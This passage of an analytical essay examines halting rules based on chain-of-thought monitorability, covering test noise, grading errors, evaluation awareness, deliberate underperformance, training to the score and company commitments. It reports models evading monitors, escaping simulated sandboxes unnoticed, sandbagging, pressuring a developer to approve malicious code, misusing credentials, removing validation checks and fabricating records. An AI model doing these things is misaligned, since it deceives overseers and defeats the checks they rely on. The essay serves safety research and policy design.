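Running the test four times on fresh cases and pooling the results has the same effect as using 800 cases. This halves the standard error, but false halts fall slowly as cases are added because the true score is so close to the limit. Reducing them to 5% with the limit at 0.80 would take about 4,000 cases of each kind. The last row shows much better results from a larger test with the limit halfway between the two true scores. However, a model with a true score exactly at that limit, 0.78, would fail half the time no matter how many cases the testers used.

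The share of mistaken halts also depends on how many models are inadequate. Suppose 90 of every 100 models have a true score of 0.81 and the other ten have 0.75. The smallest test, with a limit of 0.80, would stop about 32 adequate models and nine or ten inadequate ones. About three in four halts would be mistakes, and companies would soon treat a failed test as a nuisance. The larger test, with a limit of 0.78, would stop about one adequate model and almost all the inadequate ones.

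Setting a separate limit for each environment prevents a good average from hiding one dangerous failure, but it also makes noise more likely to cause a false halt. If a rule had 24 limits, each with an independent 5% chance of a false halt, an adequate model would have a 71% chance of failing at least one. Keeping the overall chance near 5% would require a false-halt rate of only about 0.2% for each limit.

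OpenAI's public results weren't designed to be that precise. Guan and colleagues report a score on an outcome-property test if the test has at least three positive cases. With three, a single miss lowers the measured detection rate from 100% to 67%. Three cases may be acceptable for a graph that researchers read with care, but they are far too few for a rule that halts a company's development.

### Errors that more cases don't fix

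A larger test doesn't help if the grading is wrong. When OpenAI reviewed Astra's results on Confirmation Consent, it found that most of the CoT-only monitor's apparent misses were disagreements between the monitor and the grader. In some, Astra relied on approval that the user gave in a later message, which the monitor couldn't see. In others, the monitor and the grader disagreed about which file operation needed permission.

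Suppose the monitor's true rates are again 0.90, but 5% of the cases labelled harmful are in fact harmless. The monitor flags 90% of the harmful cases and 10% of the mislabelled ones, so its measured detection rate is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86. The measured score is 0.86 × 0.90 = 0.774. With a limit of 0.80, the model might still pass a small test by luck, but it would fail a very large one every time.

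The score also depends on the monitor. In its study of cheating on cybersecurity tests, UK AISI revised its monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then used cases people had found by hand to estimate how much cheating the monitor missed. It treats its counts as lower bounds. If a halting rule named one monitor permanently, that monitor might become too weak to follow newer models and cause false halts at companies with better monitors. But if companies could upgrade the monitor before each test, a better monitor might keep the score level while the reasoning became less informative. Testers could avoid both problems by using an old monitor to track changes in the model and the company's current monitor to decide whether to halt.

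Elicitation can also bias the result. In a sabotage test, weak elicitation tends to cause false passes, because the model doesn't show its full ability to evade the monitor. A pass would also be false if a company earned it using follow-up questions, like those in *Monitoring Monitorability*, but didn't ask them during ordinary use. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* that scores also depend on how demanding the test cases are.

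### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. OpenAI said in December 2026 that this ability increases with each generation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Stronger models more easily notice synthetic data, inconsistent responses from simulated tools, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular behaviour, so a test that seemed realistic to one model may look artificial to the next.

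Knowing about a monitor can also change a model's behaviour, as it did in OpenAI's tests of Astra with the decoy storage system. When the instructions didn't mention monitoring, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught every successful attack. When the instructions announced the monitor, Astra wrote less and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. It caught fewer still when OpenAI told Astra to hide what it was doing. If OpenAI had never announced the monitor, it would have recorded perfect detection for a model that could evade the monitor when told about it.

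A developer can check for this effect by running the same test with and without the announcement, and can then use the lower score. That may not work for long. Mowshowitz expects later models to assume that someone always reads their reasoning. The two scores would then match even if the model was hiding things in both conditions.

UK AISI reported related results in December 2026. In 96% of runs in a pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

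The institute also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Mythos refused to try in 64% of runs, and the 45% excludes these. When they are included, it escaped undetected in about 16% of runs, so a limit of 20% would halt the company only if refusals were excluded. Excluding them is safer for a halting rule, because a model that refuses in a test might not refuse elsewhere.

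### Awareness that models don't mention

Testers can search a model's reasoning for remarks about being in a test, but Anthropic has evidence that this misses much of a model's test awareness. It used natural language autoencoders, which turn a model's internal numbers into plain-language explanations, on Claude Opus 4.6. In one scenario, Opus could blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down. It refused on ethical grounds and never mentioned a test, but the explanations described the situation as constructed to manipulate it. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, the method found test awareness at rates above 5% in ten of 16 evaluations, while Opus voiced it at rates near zero in most of them.

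These explanations are correct on general topics about 64% of the time and on specific quotations or numbers only 24% of the time. They are therefore better evidence that some awareness goes unmentioned than of how much goes unmentioned.

A common correction for test awareness is to leave out tasks in which a model voices it. In OpenAI's simulation of internal coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs and Sol's in 2.8%. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model voiced such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This suggests that voiced awareness doesn't fully explain the difference, but awareness that the models didn't write down could still have affected the results.

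Anthropic has also tried to measure how often a model's awareness of being tested affects what it does. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal numbers reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores how clearly those readings connect test awareness to a choice the model made. The judge found a connection in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic reported neither the direction nor the size of the effect. A regulator would need both, because the 43% figure alone doesn't show whether a score is too high or too low, or by how much.

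### Which way awareness biases a score

Several experiments suggest that models look safer than they are when they are aware of being tested. When OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, removed remarks about testing from older models' reasoning, the models took more covert actions. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to one cheating test saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. Cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice ran this experiment in a couple of days and calls the result very tentative.

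Such an effect would also make a monitorability score noisier, because testers would have fewer examples of misbehaviour for the monitor to detect. If the cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, 200 runs would produce about 14 examples instead of about 68, and the standard error of the detection rate would more than double.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared six models' behaviour in an OpenAI test of whether they respect warnings with their behaviour in roughly similar real coding sessions. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. They voiced awareness of a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. A model's guess about what the test measured mattered most. Models succeeded in 61.3% of runs where they correctly guessed that they should respect the warnings, but in only 22.8% of runs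 where they guessed that the warnings were malicious instructions they should resist. Infobae reports that the researchers regard the small number of models and the rough matching as limits on their conclusions.

A rule therefore can't correct for test awareness by subtracting a fixed amount from every score. Even experts with direct access to the tests disagree about why particular models behaved as they did. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a UK AISI test in which the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. It also reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test.

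### Models that fail on purpose

Deliberate underperformance is especially damaging to a CoT necessity test, because a model passes that test by failing the task. Suppose a model can complete 40% of a set of sabotage-planning problems without writing out its reasoning, and the rule allows 1%. If it recognises the test and deliberately answers wrongly, the testers will record a score near zero and conclude that it has to write its plans down. It could also get a reassuring score on a controllability test by ignoring the instructions, or pass Hubinger's gate by letting the monitor catch it.

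At the end of 2025, UK AISI had found that models could sometimes underperform when told to but had no evidence that they tried to do so spontaneously, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control* (2026). Since then, the evidence that models can underperform deliberately has grown much more than the evidence that they are inclined to. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a set of software tasks and avoid detection, the first layer of its production monitoring system flagged only 2.1% of the deliberate failures. It flagged fewer than half even when OpenAI had not asked Astra to hide them. Marcus Williams of OpenAI wrote that it feels as if Astra sometimes underperforms undetected, but that is an impression rather than a measurement.

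OpenAI also tested whether models could manipulate their monitorability scores. It asked Astra and Sol to make their reasoning more or less monitorable while they worked on its Impossible Coding Tasks. Sol's score hardly changed. Astra could lower its score but apparently couldn't raise it. A model that can only lower its monitorability could still avoid a halt if it recognised the test, by writing normally during the test to keep its score high and becoming less monitorable afterwards.

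Testers have some ways to detect deliberate failure without reading the model's reasoning. Mowshowitz points out that a model can easily get a low score on one test on purpose, but that keeping its results consistent across many tests is much harder. A model should be suspected if it solves hard problems without writing out its reasoning but fails easier ones that use the same skills. Training the model on the test tasks, as Hubinger suggests, may also help because it rewards success. It won't work on a model that fails every attempt, because there is then no success to reward.

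### Training until the score recovers

Once a company's next model depends on a score, its staff will look for ways to raise the score. Some of these, such as correcting a training mistake, also make the model easier to monitor, but others raise only the score. Because most of the datasets in OpenAI's suite are public, a developer could train a model on similar tasks until it openly described its cheating on coding puzzles. The model might still write nothing revealing when it disabled a monitor on a company server. If the model's score rose from 0.70 to 0.86 on published tests but only to 0.71 on tests the developer had never seen, a rule that required at least 0.80 on the published tests would wrongly pass it.

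A company can get the same result without training on the tests. Suppose it has ten versions of a model, each with a true score of 0.75, and tests each on 200 cases of each kind. The chance that at least one version will score above 0.80 is better than one in three. Testing a single version ten times and reporting the best score gives the same chance. The rule should therefore fix the number of attempts in advance and count all the results.

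Tests that a developer builds after a failure have a milder version of this problem. They are useful for checking that the same failure hasn't returned, but the developer has usually just trained the model to avoid that failure, so a good score is weak evidence about other failures. The Frontier Model Forum warns that technical and commercial pressures could end the opportunity that readable reasoning provides. A halting rule adds to the commercial pressure because a low score would cost the developer money.

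### Which mistakes the remedies reduce

Held-out tests, which the developer doesn't see or train on, mainly reduce false passes caused by training to the score. When OpenAI tested Astra's resistance to jailbreaks, it similarly drew half the prompts from an attacker model it had not used to generate training data. For a halting rule, an outside body would probably have to hold the tests and replace them regularly, because a company that runs the model on its own computers can see the prompts. Held-out tests do less about evaluation awareness, because a model can recognise that it is being tested even when the test is new to it.

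Outside evaluators can reduce false passes that arise when a company chooses a favourable monitor, weak elicitation or its best result. They can also prevent false halts by finding errors in the answer key. But they need time and access. Apollo Research had three days to test a near-final version of Astra and could read its chain of thought for only two of them. Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. UK AISI received summaries of Astra's reasoning through OpenAI's public interface, and up to 80% of them were missing in long simulated cyberattacks.

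Evidence from real use can reduce both kinds of mistake that evaluation awareness causes, because real tasks contain fewer signs of a test. But for a halting rule, this evidence is available only after the company has started using the model, and it includes only the misbehaviour that the company's monitors or staff notice.

OpenAI now combines three methods: fixed tests, observation during training and use, and adversarial audits, in which AI agents with a large computing budget search for failures. The audits have found models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records. But the audits don't show how often such behaviour occurs in practice, so a rule couldn't easily set a numerical limit on their results. OpenAI considers the three methods together stronger evidence than any one alone, according to РБК-Украина's *OpenAI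 обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*.

How much a combination helps depends on how the rule combines the results. Suppose a company takes three independent tests, each of which wrongly fails 5% of adequate models and wrongly passes 20% of inadequate ones:

| Rule | False halts | False passes |
|---|---|---|
| Halt if any test fails | 14% | 0.8% |
| Halt if at least two tests fail | 0.7% | 10% |

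If a false pass would do much more harm than a false halt, halting on any failure is the better choice, and testers can use larger samples to limit the extra false halts. But the 0.8% figure holds only if the tests' errors are independent. A model that recognised all three tests and adjusted its behaviour in each could pass them all, and the real false-pass rate could then be close to the 20% for a single test.

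## Combined rules and the commitments made so far

A model that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over, but it can't change its own architecture. A ban on risky architectures could therefore stop a model that would evade detection in every test, while testing can identify a model with a standard architecture that has become hard to monitor. Several researchers have proposed rules that combine bans and tests.

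### Three ways to combine the rules

A regulator could ban risky designs but exempt any design that its developer showed to be harmless. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind came close to proposing this in their September 2026 essay *The case for reasoning transparency*. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) summarises the essay as calling for commitments from developers, or possibly regulation, to preserve transparent architectures. A developer whose model departed from written reasoning would have to show that monitorability had not suffered.

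Another option is to put every model through a gate like Hubinger's but test new designs harder. Redwood Research describes how to test models at several levels of elicitation, although it proposes transparency rather than a halt. Testers give a model an ordinary task and a harmful side task. They first tell the model to avoid a monitor that reads its reasoning, then search for a better prompt, and then train the model to do the harmful task covertly. Redwood thinks some training may be necessary in case the model is underperforming on purpose. A rule could accept the simple prompt for a standard design but require the training for a design with much greater opaque serial depth.

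Redwood also suggests spotting suspicious designs from their results. If plain models have historically gained one point of no-CoT capability for every two points of overall capability, a new model that gained two points of each would have improved at reasoning without a chain of thought twice as fast as expected. That would justify closer testing even if nobody outside the company knew how the model worked.

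The strictest option is to enforce both conditions, so that companies may not build banned designs and every other model must still pass the gate. Hubinger's main critic suggested this in the discussion of *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*. The critic thought the ban would reduce pressure on the gate, because companies would less often bring it an expensive model designed to reason silently. Readable text would also keep revealing problems that the tests didn't cover, and interpretability researchers would gain time.

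The three rules can treat the same model differently. In a made-up example, a company trains a plain model and a looped one on the same data and has each attempt sabotage 400 times. The company's monitor catches 95% of the plain model's attempts and 93% of the looped model's. After testers train the looped model to evade the monitor, its catch rate falls to 91%. The gate requires the monitor to catch at least 90%.

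| Rule | What the company must show | Result for the looped model |
|---|---|---|
| Design ban with a measured exemption | The loops have not reduced monitorability | Blocked, because the company can't show this |
| Gate with closer testing for new designs | The monitor catches at least 90% even after the extra training | Permitted at 91% |
| Both conditions at once | The model has no loops, and the monitor catches at least 90% | Blocked whatever its score |

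The exemption and the gate give different results mainly because they assign the burden of proof differently. With 400 attempts by each model, the two-point gap has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the true loss could plausibly be anywhere from zero to five points. Under the exemption, that uncertainty counts against the company. If the rule tolerated a one-point loss and the two designs were equally easy to monitor, the company would need about 2,600 attempts by each model for an even chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the loss was within the limit.

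The exemption has a serious gap, though. It never applies to the plain model, so it wouldn't stop that model if ordinary scaling reduced the monitor's catch rate to 70%. It would also allow a looped model with the same rate, because the loops would not have lowered it. An exemption therefore needs a minimum score as well as a comparison with the plain model.

Enforcing both conditions closes that gap, but the company has to give up the looped model's efficiency even if the loops are harmless. The gate with closer testing lets the company keep that efficiency if the loops are harmless, and it covers every cause of lost monitorability that its tests can detect. But it gives the least protection against a model that recognises the tests, because it has no condition that applies regardless of the results.

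### Publishing measurements instead of promising a score

The same critic proposed an alternative to any pass mark. Companies would commit to publishing how monitorable their internally deployed models are, and a third party would check their methods and unredacted results. Companies could then use tests that are too immature to base a halt on, such as having one team train a hidden flaw into a model to see whether another team notices it.

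Jacob Davies and Oliver Guest worked out a version of this idea for a workshop at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, in a paper also called *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. They asked developers to give outsiders access to chains of thought and to report four indicators: naturalness, faithfulness, detection and uplift. Davies and Bearman's update, from November 2026, counts access as a fifth indicator and adds information about the model's design. It also repeats the paper's audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, using disclosures up to mid-October:

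| Indicator | What a developer would provide | Audit result for all three companies |
|---|---|---|
| Access and architecture | Raw chains of thought and relevant design details, for qualified outsiders | Partial |
| Naturalness | An average rating, from 0 to 4, of how easily a person can follow the reasoning | Partial |
| Faithfulness | Results from several tests, each aimed at a different way reasoning can mislead | Partial |
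| Detection | The share of harmful acts that get past the monitoring system | Partial |
| Uplift | How much better monitors do when they can read the chain of thought | Full |

Both versions conclude that no developer has reported all the indicators, but that each indicator has been reported by at least one. Davies and Bearman take this as evidence that companies could report all of them. But a partial mark can mean that a company tested only one kind of task, or published its result in a research paper rather than with the model. Google DeepMind gets a partial mark for faithfulness although it doesn't systematically report such tests in its safety reports. Even for uplift, the companies use different tasks and measures, so readers can't tell whose models are easiest to monitor.

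The disclosures show that OpenAI isn't the only company with a problem. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its past models, though the model's reasoning remained legible and informative. The model had no more control over its reasoning than Gemini 3.1 Pro did at the same length. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control over its reasoning than Mythos Preview did with the most effective prompt.

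Disclosure may invite less gaming than a pass mark because no single number decides whether a company can use its model. A company whose model scores 0.79 has a lot to gain from one more hundredth if the pass mark is 0.80, but almost nothing to gain if it only has to publish the score. Davies and Bearman also avoid prescribing particular tests, so that developers have no fixed target to train towards. They expect the indicators to serve as checks on one another as well. If a company improved its faithfulness score while its monitors kept missing harmful acts, its published results would be visibly inconsistent.

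But companies that choose their own tests can pick ones that flatter them, and more freedom makes the companies harder to compare. Davies and Bearman want outside evaluators to repeat the audit with much deeper access, working inside the companies or through an independent verification organisation. Even those evaluators might struggle to see every cause of obscured reasoning. Davies and Bearman chose their indicators from 21 candidates and rejected a measure of training pressure on the chain of thought. They consider such pressure the best-documented cause of obscured reasoning, but gave the measure the lowest possible mark for how well outsiders could verify it.

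Publishing a bad result also doesn't stop anyone from releasing the model. OpenAI disclosed Astra's decline, drew heavy criticism, including from a US senator, and released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman accept that reputational pressure alone may not be enough. Disclosure could still help people who want a halting rule, because several generations of comparable scores would make it easier for regulators to choose a sensible limit.

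### What companies and governments have promised

OpenAI has made the promise closest to a halting trigger. The Stack quotes the company's commitment, made with Astra's release, to "not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to demonstrate alignment generalisation, meaning that a model's good behaviour carries over to situations that differ from its training and tests. As worded, the promise doesn't specify a figure for the limit, a test or who decides when OpenAI has reached it.

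The promise also lets OpenAI go past the limit if it finds other evidence that its models are aligned. That is reasonable in principle, but much of the company's current evidence comes from reading chains of thought, so the exception would need evidence of a different kind. Outsiders also can't check whether OpenAI is keeping the promise, because it gives no figure for the limit. When OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was better than its predecessor at evading chain-of-thought monitors in some tests, they couldn't tell how close the model came to the limit.

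OpenAI has been more specific about its internal use of models. Before staff can use an Astra-class model widely as a coding agent, it must pass alignment evaluations and then go through a period of restricted use. Monitors watch all of the model's tool use and alert people who can stop it. OpenAI paused work that didn't meet these requirements. The evaluations come at the same stage as Hubinger's gate, but they test how a model behaves, while the gate tests whether a monitor would catch bad behavior.

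Davies and Bearman quote statements by Google DeepMind and Anthropic about access for outsiders. Google DeepMind says it may let evaluators read raw chains of thought where this is proportionate to a specific aim. Anthropic says it would generally seek to share information about a model's architecture if it were highly relevant to assessing risk, but warns that such information could easily leak. Both companies keep the final decision for themselves. Several developers have already gone further, giving METR access to internal models and their raw reasoning for a pilot assessment in early 2026.

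The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers create standard monitorability tests and report the results when they release models. The recommendation doesn't require anyone to halt development after a bad result.

Government commitments are at an earlier stage. Under the White House accord of September 2026, leading companies agreed to establish standards and best practices for safety, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Reuters reported in December that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so they could still include a measure of monitorability. In Europe, the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to build in logging so that people can monitor risks. The Stack suggests that Astra's decline could therefore trouble European customers. Even a complete log can be uninformative if the model leaves out its real reasons.

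### Pachocki's proposed limits on capability

Three days after Astra's release, Jakub Pachocki warned that labs could not responsibly keep scaling at full speed for long, because none had made enough progress on alignment and monitoring. He expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Mink objected in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown* that the plan needed specifics.

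In November, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. One such milestone, according to the Free Press Journal, would be a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. Hindustan Times quotes him as wanting an industry standard that sets "a first limit on development" and specifies what companies must achieve before going beyond it, with further limits to follow.

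Pachocki's rule uses capability to trigger the halt and monitorability to decide when development can resume, whereas Hubinger's gate uses monitorability for both decisions. A company could therefore halt under Pachocki's rule before anyone had shown that its monitors were failing. The company can track perplexity while it trains the base model, so it could stop before spending the rest of the money. A base model is also probably less likely than a finished one to recognise the measurement and fail on purpose.

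A capability limit could also cover dangers that nobody has a test for. Pachocki expects new capabilities to appear as log-perplexity falls to between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be and thinks OpenAI may not be testing for them. A limit on computing power would be simpler, but a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by Mowshowitz, prefers a limit on perplexity because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

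The obvious difficulty is comparing companies. Log-perplexity is an average per token, and companies split text into tokens differently. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggested reporting bits per byte instead, which measures how well a model predicts a fixed amount of text:

Bits per byte = log-perplexity × number of tokens ÷ (number of bytes × ln 2)

Suppose two companies test their models on the same 1,000 bytes of code. The first company's system splits the code into 250 tokens, and its model has a log-perplexity of 0.70. The second company's system splits it into 200 tokens, and its model has a log-perplexity of 0.80. The second model predicts the code better despite its higher log-perplexity, because it needs only about 0.231 bits per byte and the first needs about 0.252. A rule that stops companies whose models fall below a log-perplexity of 0.75 would stop the company with the weaker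 predictor and permit the other.

Even in bits per byte, scores are comparable only if the models are tested on the same data. Microsoft could compare its model directly with OpenAI's because it used the same tokens and had permission to use OpenAI's test set, which Suleyman called a special case. A shared limit would need test data that every company could use but none had trained on. Pachocki also concedes that nobody knows how predictable the data is. On OpenAI's code, an improvement from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove about 38% of the avoidable error if the lowest achievable score were 0.60, but 60% if it were 0.66.

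Perplexity also doesn't measure the effects of what a company does after pretraining, so a limit on perplexity alone would have permitted nearly all of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. It could also have failed to detect the increase in Astra's control over its reasoning, which happened during reinforcement learning. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity doesn't reflect gains made after pretraining, and his proposal includes other measurements. Those measurements would have to include tests of the finished model to cover this gap.

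The proposal would still face the problems of measuring monitorability, because a company that reached the limit would have to prove that its new monitors worked.

Any shared limit also depends on competitors. Microsoft supported OpenAI's disclosure and published its own figure. Anthropic had not published one when Mowshowitz wrote, and he thought securities law might make doing so difficult, because the company is in a quiet period until 14 December following its stock-market listing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for the industry to "pace the frontier", but the company's prospectus says the call does not describe Anthropic's own development or release timelines.

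### What could lift a halt

All these rules need a way for a company to resume development if it can't restore readable reasoning. In December 2026, UK AISI judged that other methods cannot yet fully replace readable reasoning. A company that halted now because of lost readability would therefore have to change its model or wait for better methods, unless the rule accepted a partial substitute for some uses.

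Monitoring actions alone is the most developed substitute, but it too is becoming less reliable in some settings. Claude Mythos 5.2 and the newest model UK AISI tested, code-named DERWENT, both escaped the institute's weakest simulated sandbox unnoticed more often than earlier models had. DERWENT, whose developer the institute did not disclose, did so in 32% of the attempts it carried out, 凤凰网 reports. The monitor rarely missed the most complicated escapes, so action monitoring might justify resuming work in a strong sandbox, where any escape would have to be elaborate, but not in a weak one.

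Activation monitoring looks for warning signs in a model's internal numbers while it works. It doesn't need readable text, but it may depend on the model's design as much as chain-of-thought monitoring does. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* examined monitors meant to detect when a model is confidently wrong. Across 14 models, an average of 60.3% of the apparent signal disappeared after the researchers accounted for the confidence already visible in the model's output. How much useful signal remained depended on the model's architecture and training. The study concerned errors rather than sabotage, but it suggests that a new design could weaken both chain-of-thought monitoring and the activation monitoring intended to replace it. A company would have to show that its activation monitor worked on the model it wanted to use, not just on older ones.

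Several imperfect monitors may be enough when combined. If the chain-of-thought monitor now catches only 60% of sabotage attempts and an activation monitor catches 70% of the rest, together they catch 1 − 0.40 × 0.30 = 88%. For the pair to reach 95%, the activation monitor would have to catch 87.5% of the attempts the chain-of-thought monitor misses. Those attempts may be the hardest to catch, so the activation monitor's average score on all attempts could be misleading.

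Interpretability methods might also supply the explanations that investigators need. Redwood describes a way to test this, although it designed the test for comparing architectures and training methods. Researchers give a model a realistic flaw, such as cheating whenever it believes a task is impossible. Auditors who don't know about the flaw then have to work out what the model does, what motivates it, what triggers it and what kind of training could have caused it. If they do as well with an interpretability method as they once did with readable reasoning, that would be good evidence that the method can replace readable reasoning in investigations.

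The company must also run the substitute monitor wherever the model operates. OpenAI has said that its chain-of-thought monitoring, had it been running, would probably have caught the attack on Hugging Face. Davies and Bearman add that METR's later attempts to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring exposed weaknesses in coverage. A high detection score should therefore lift a halt only for the systems the monitor covers.
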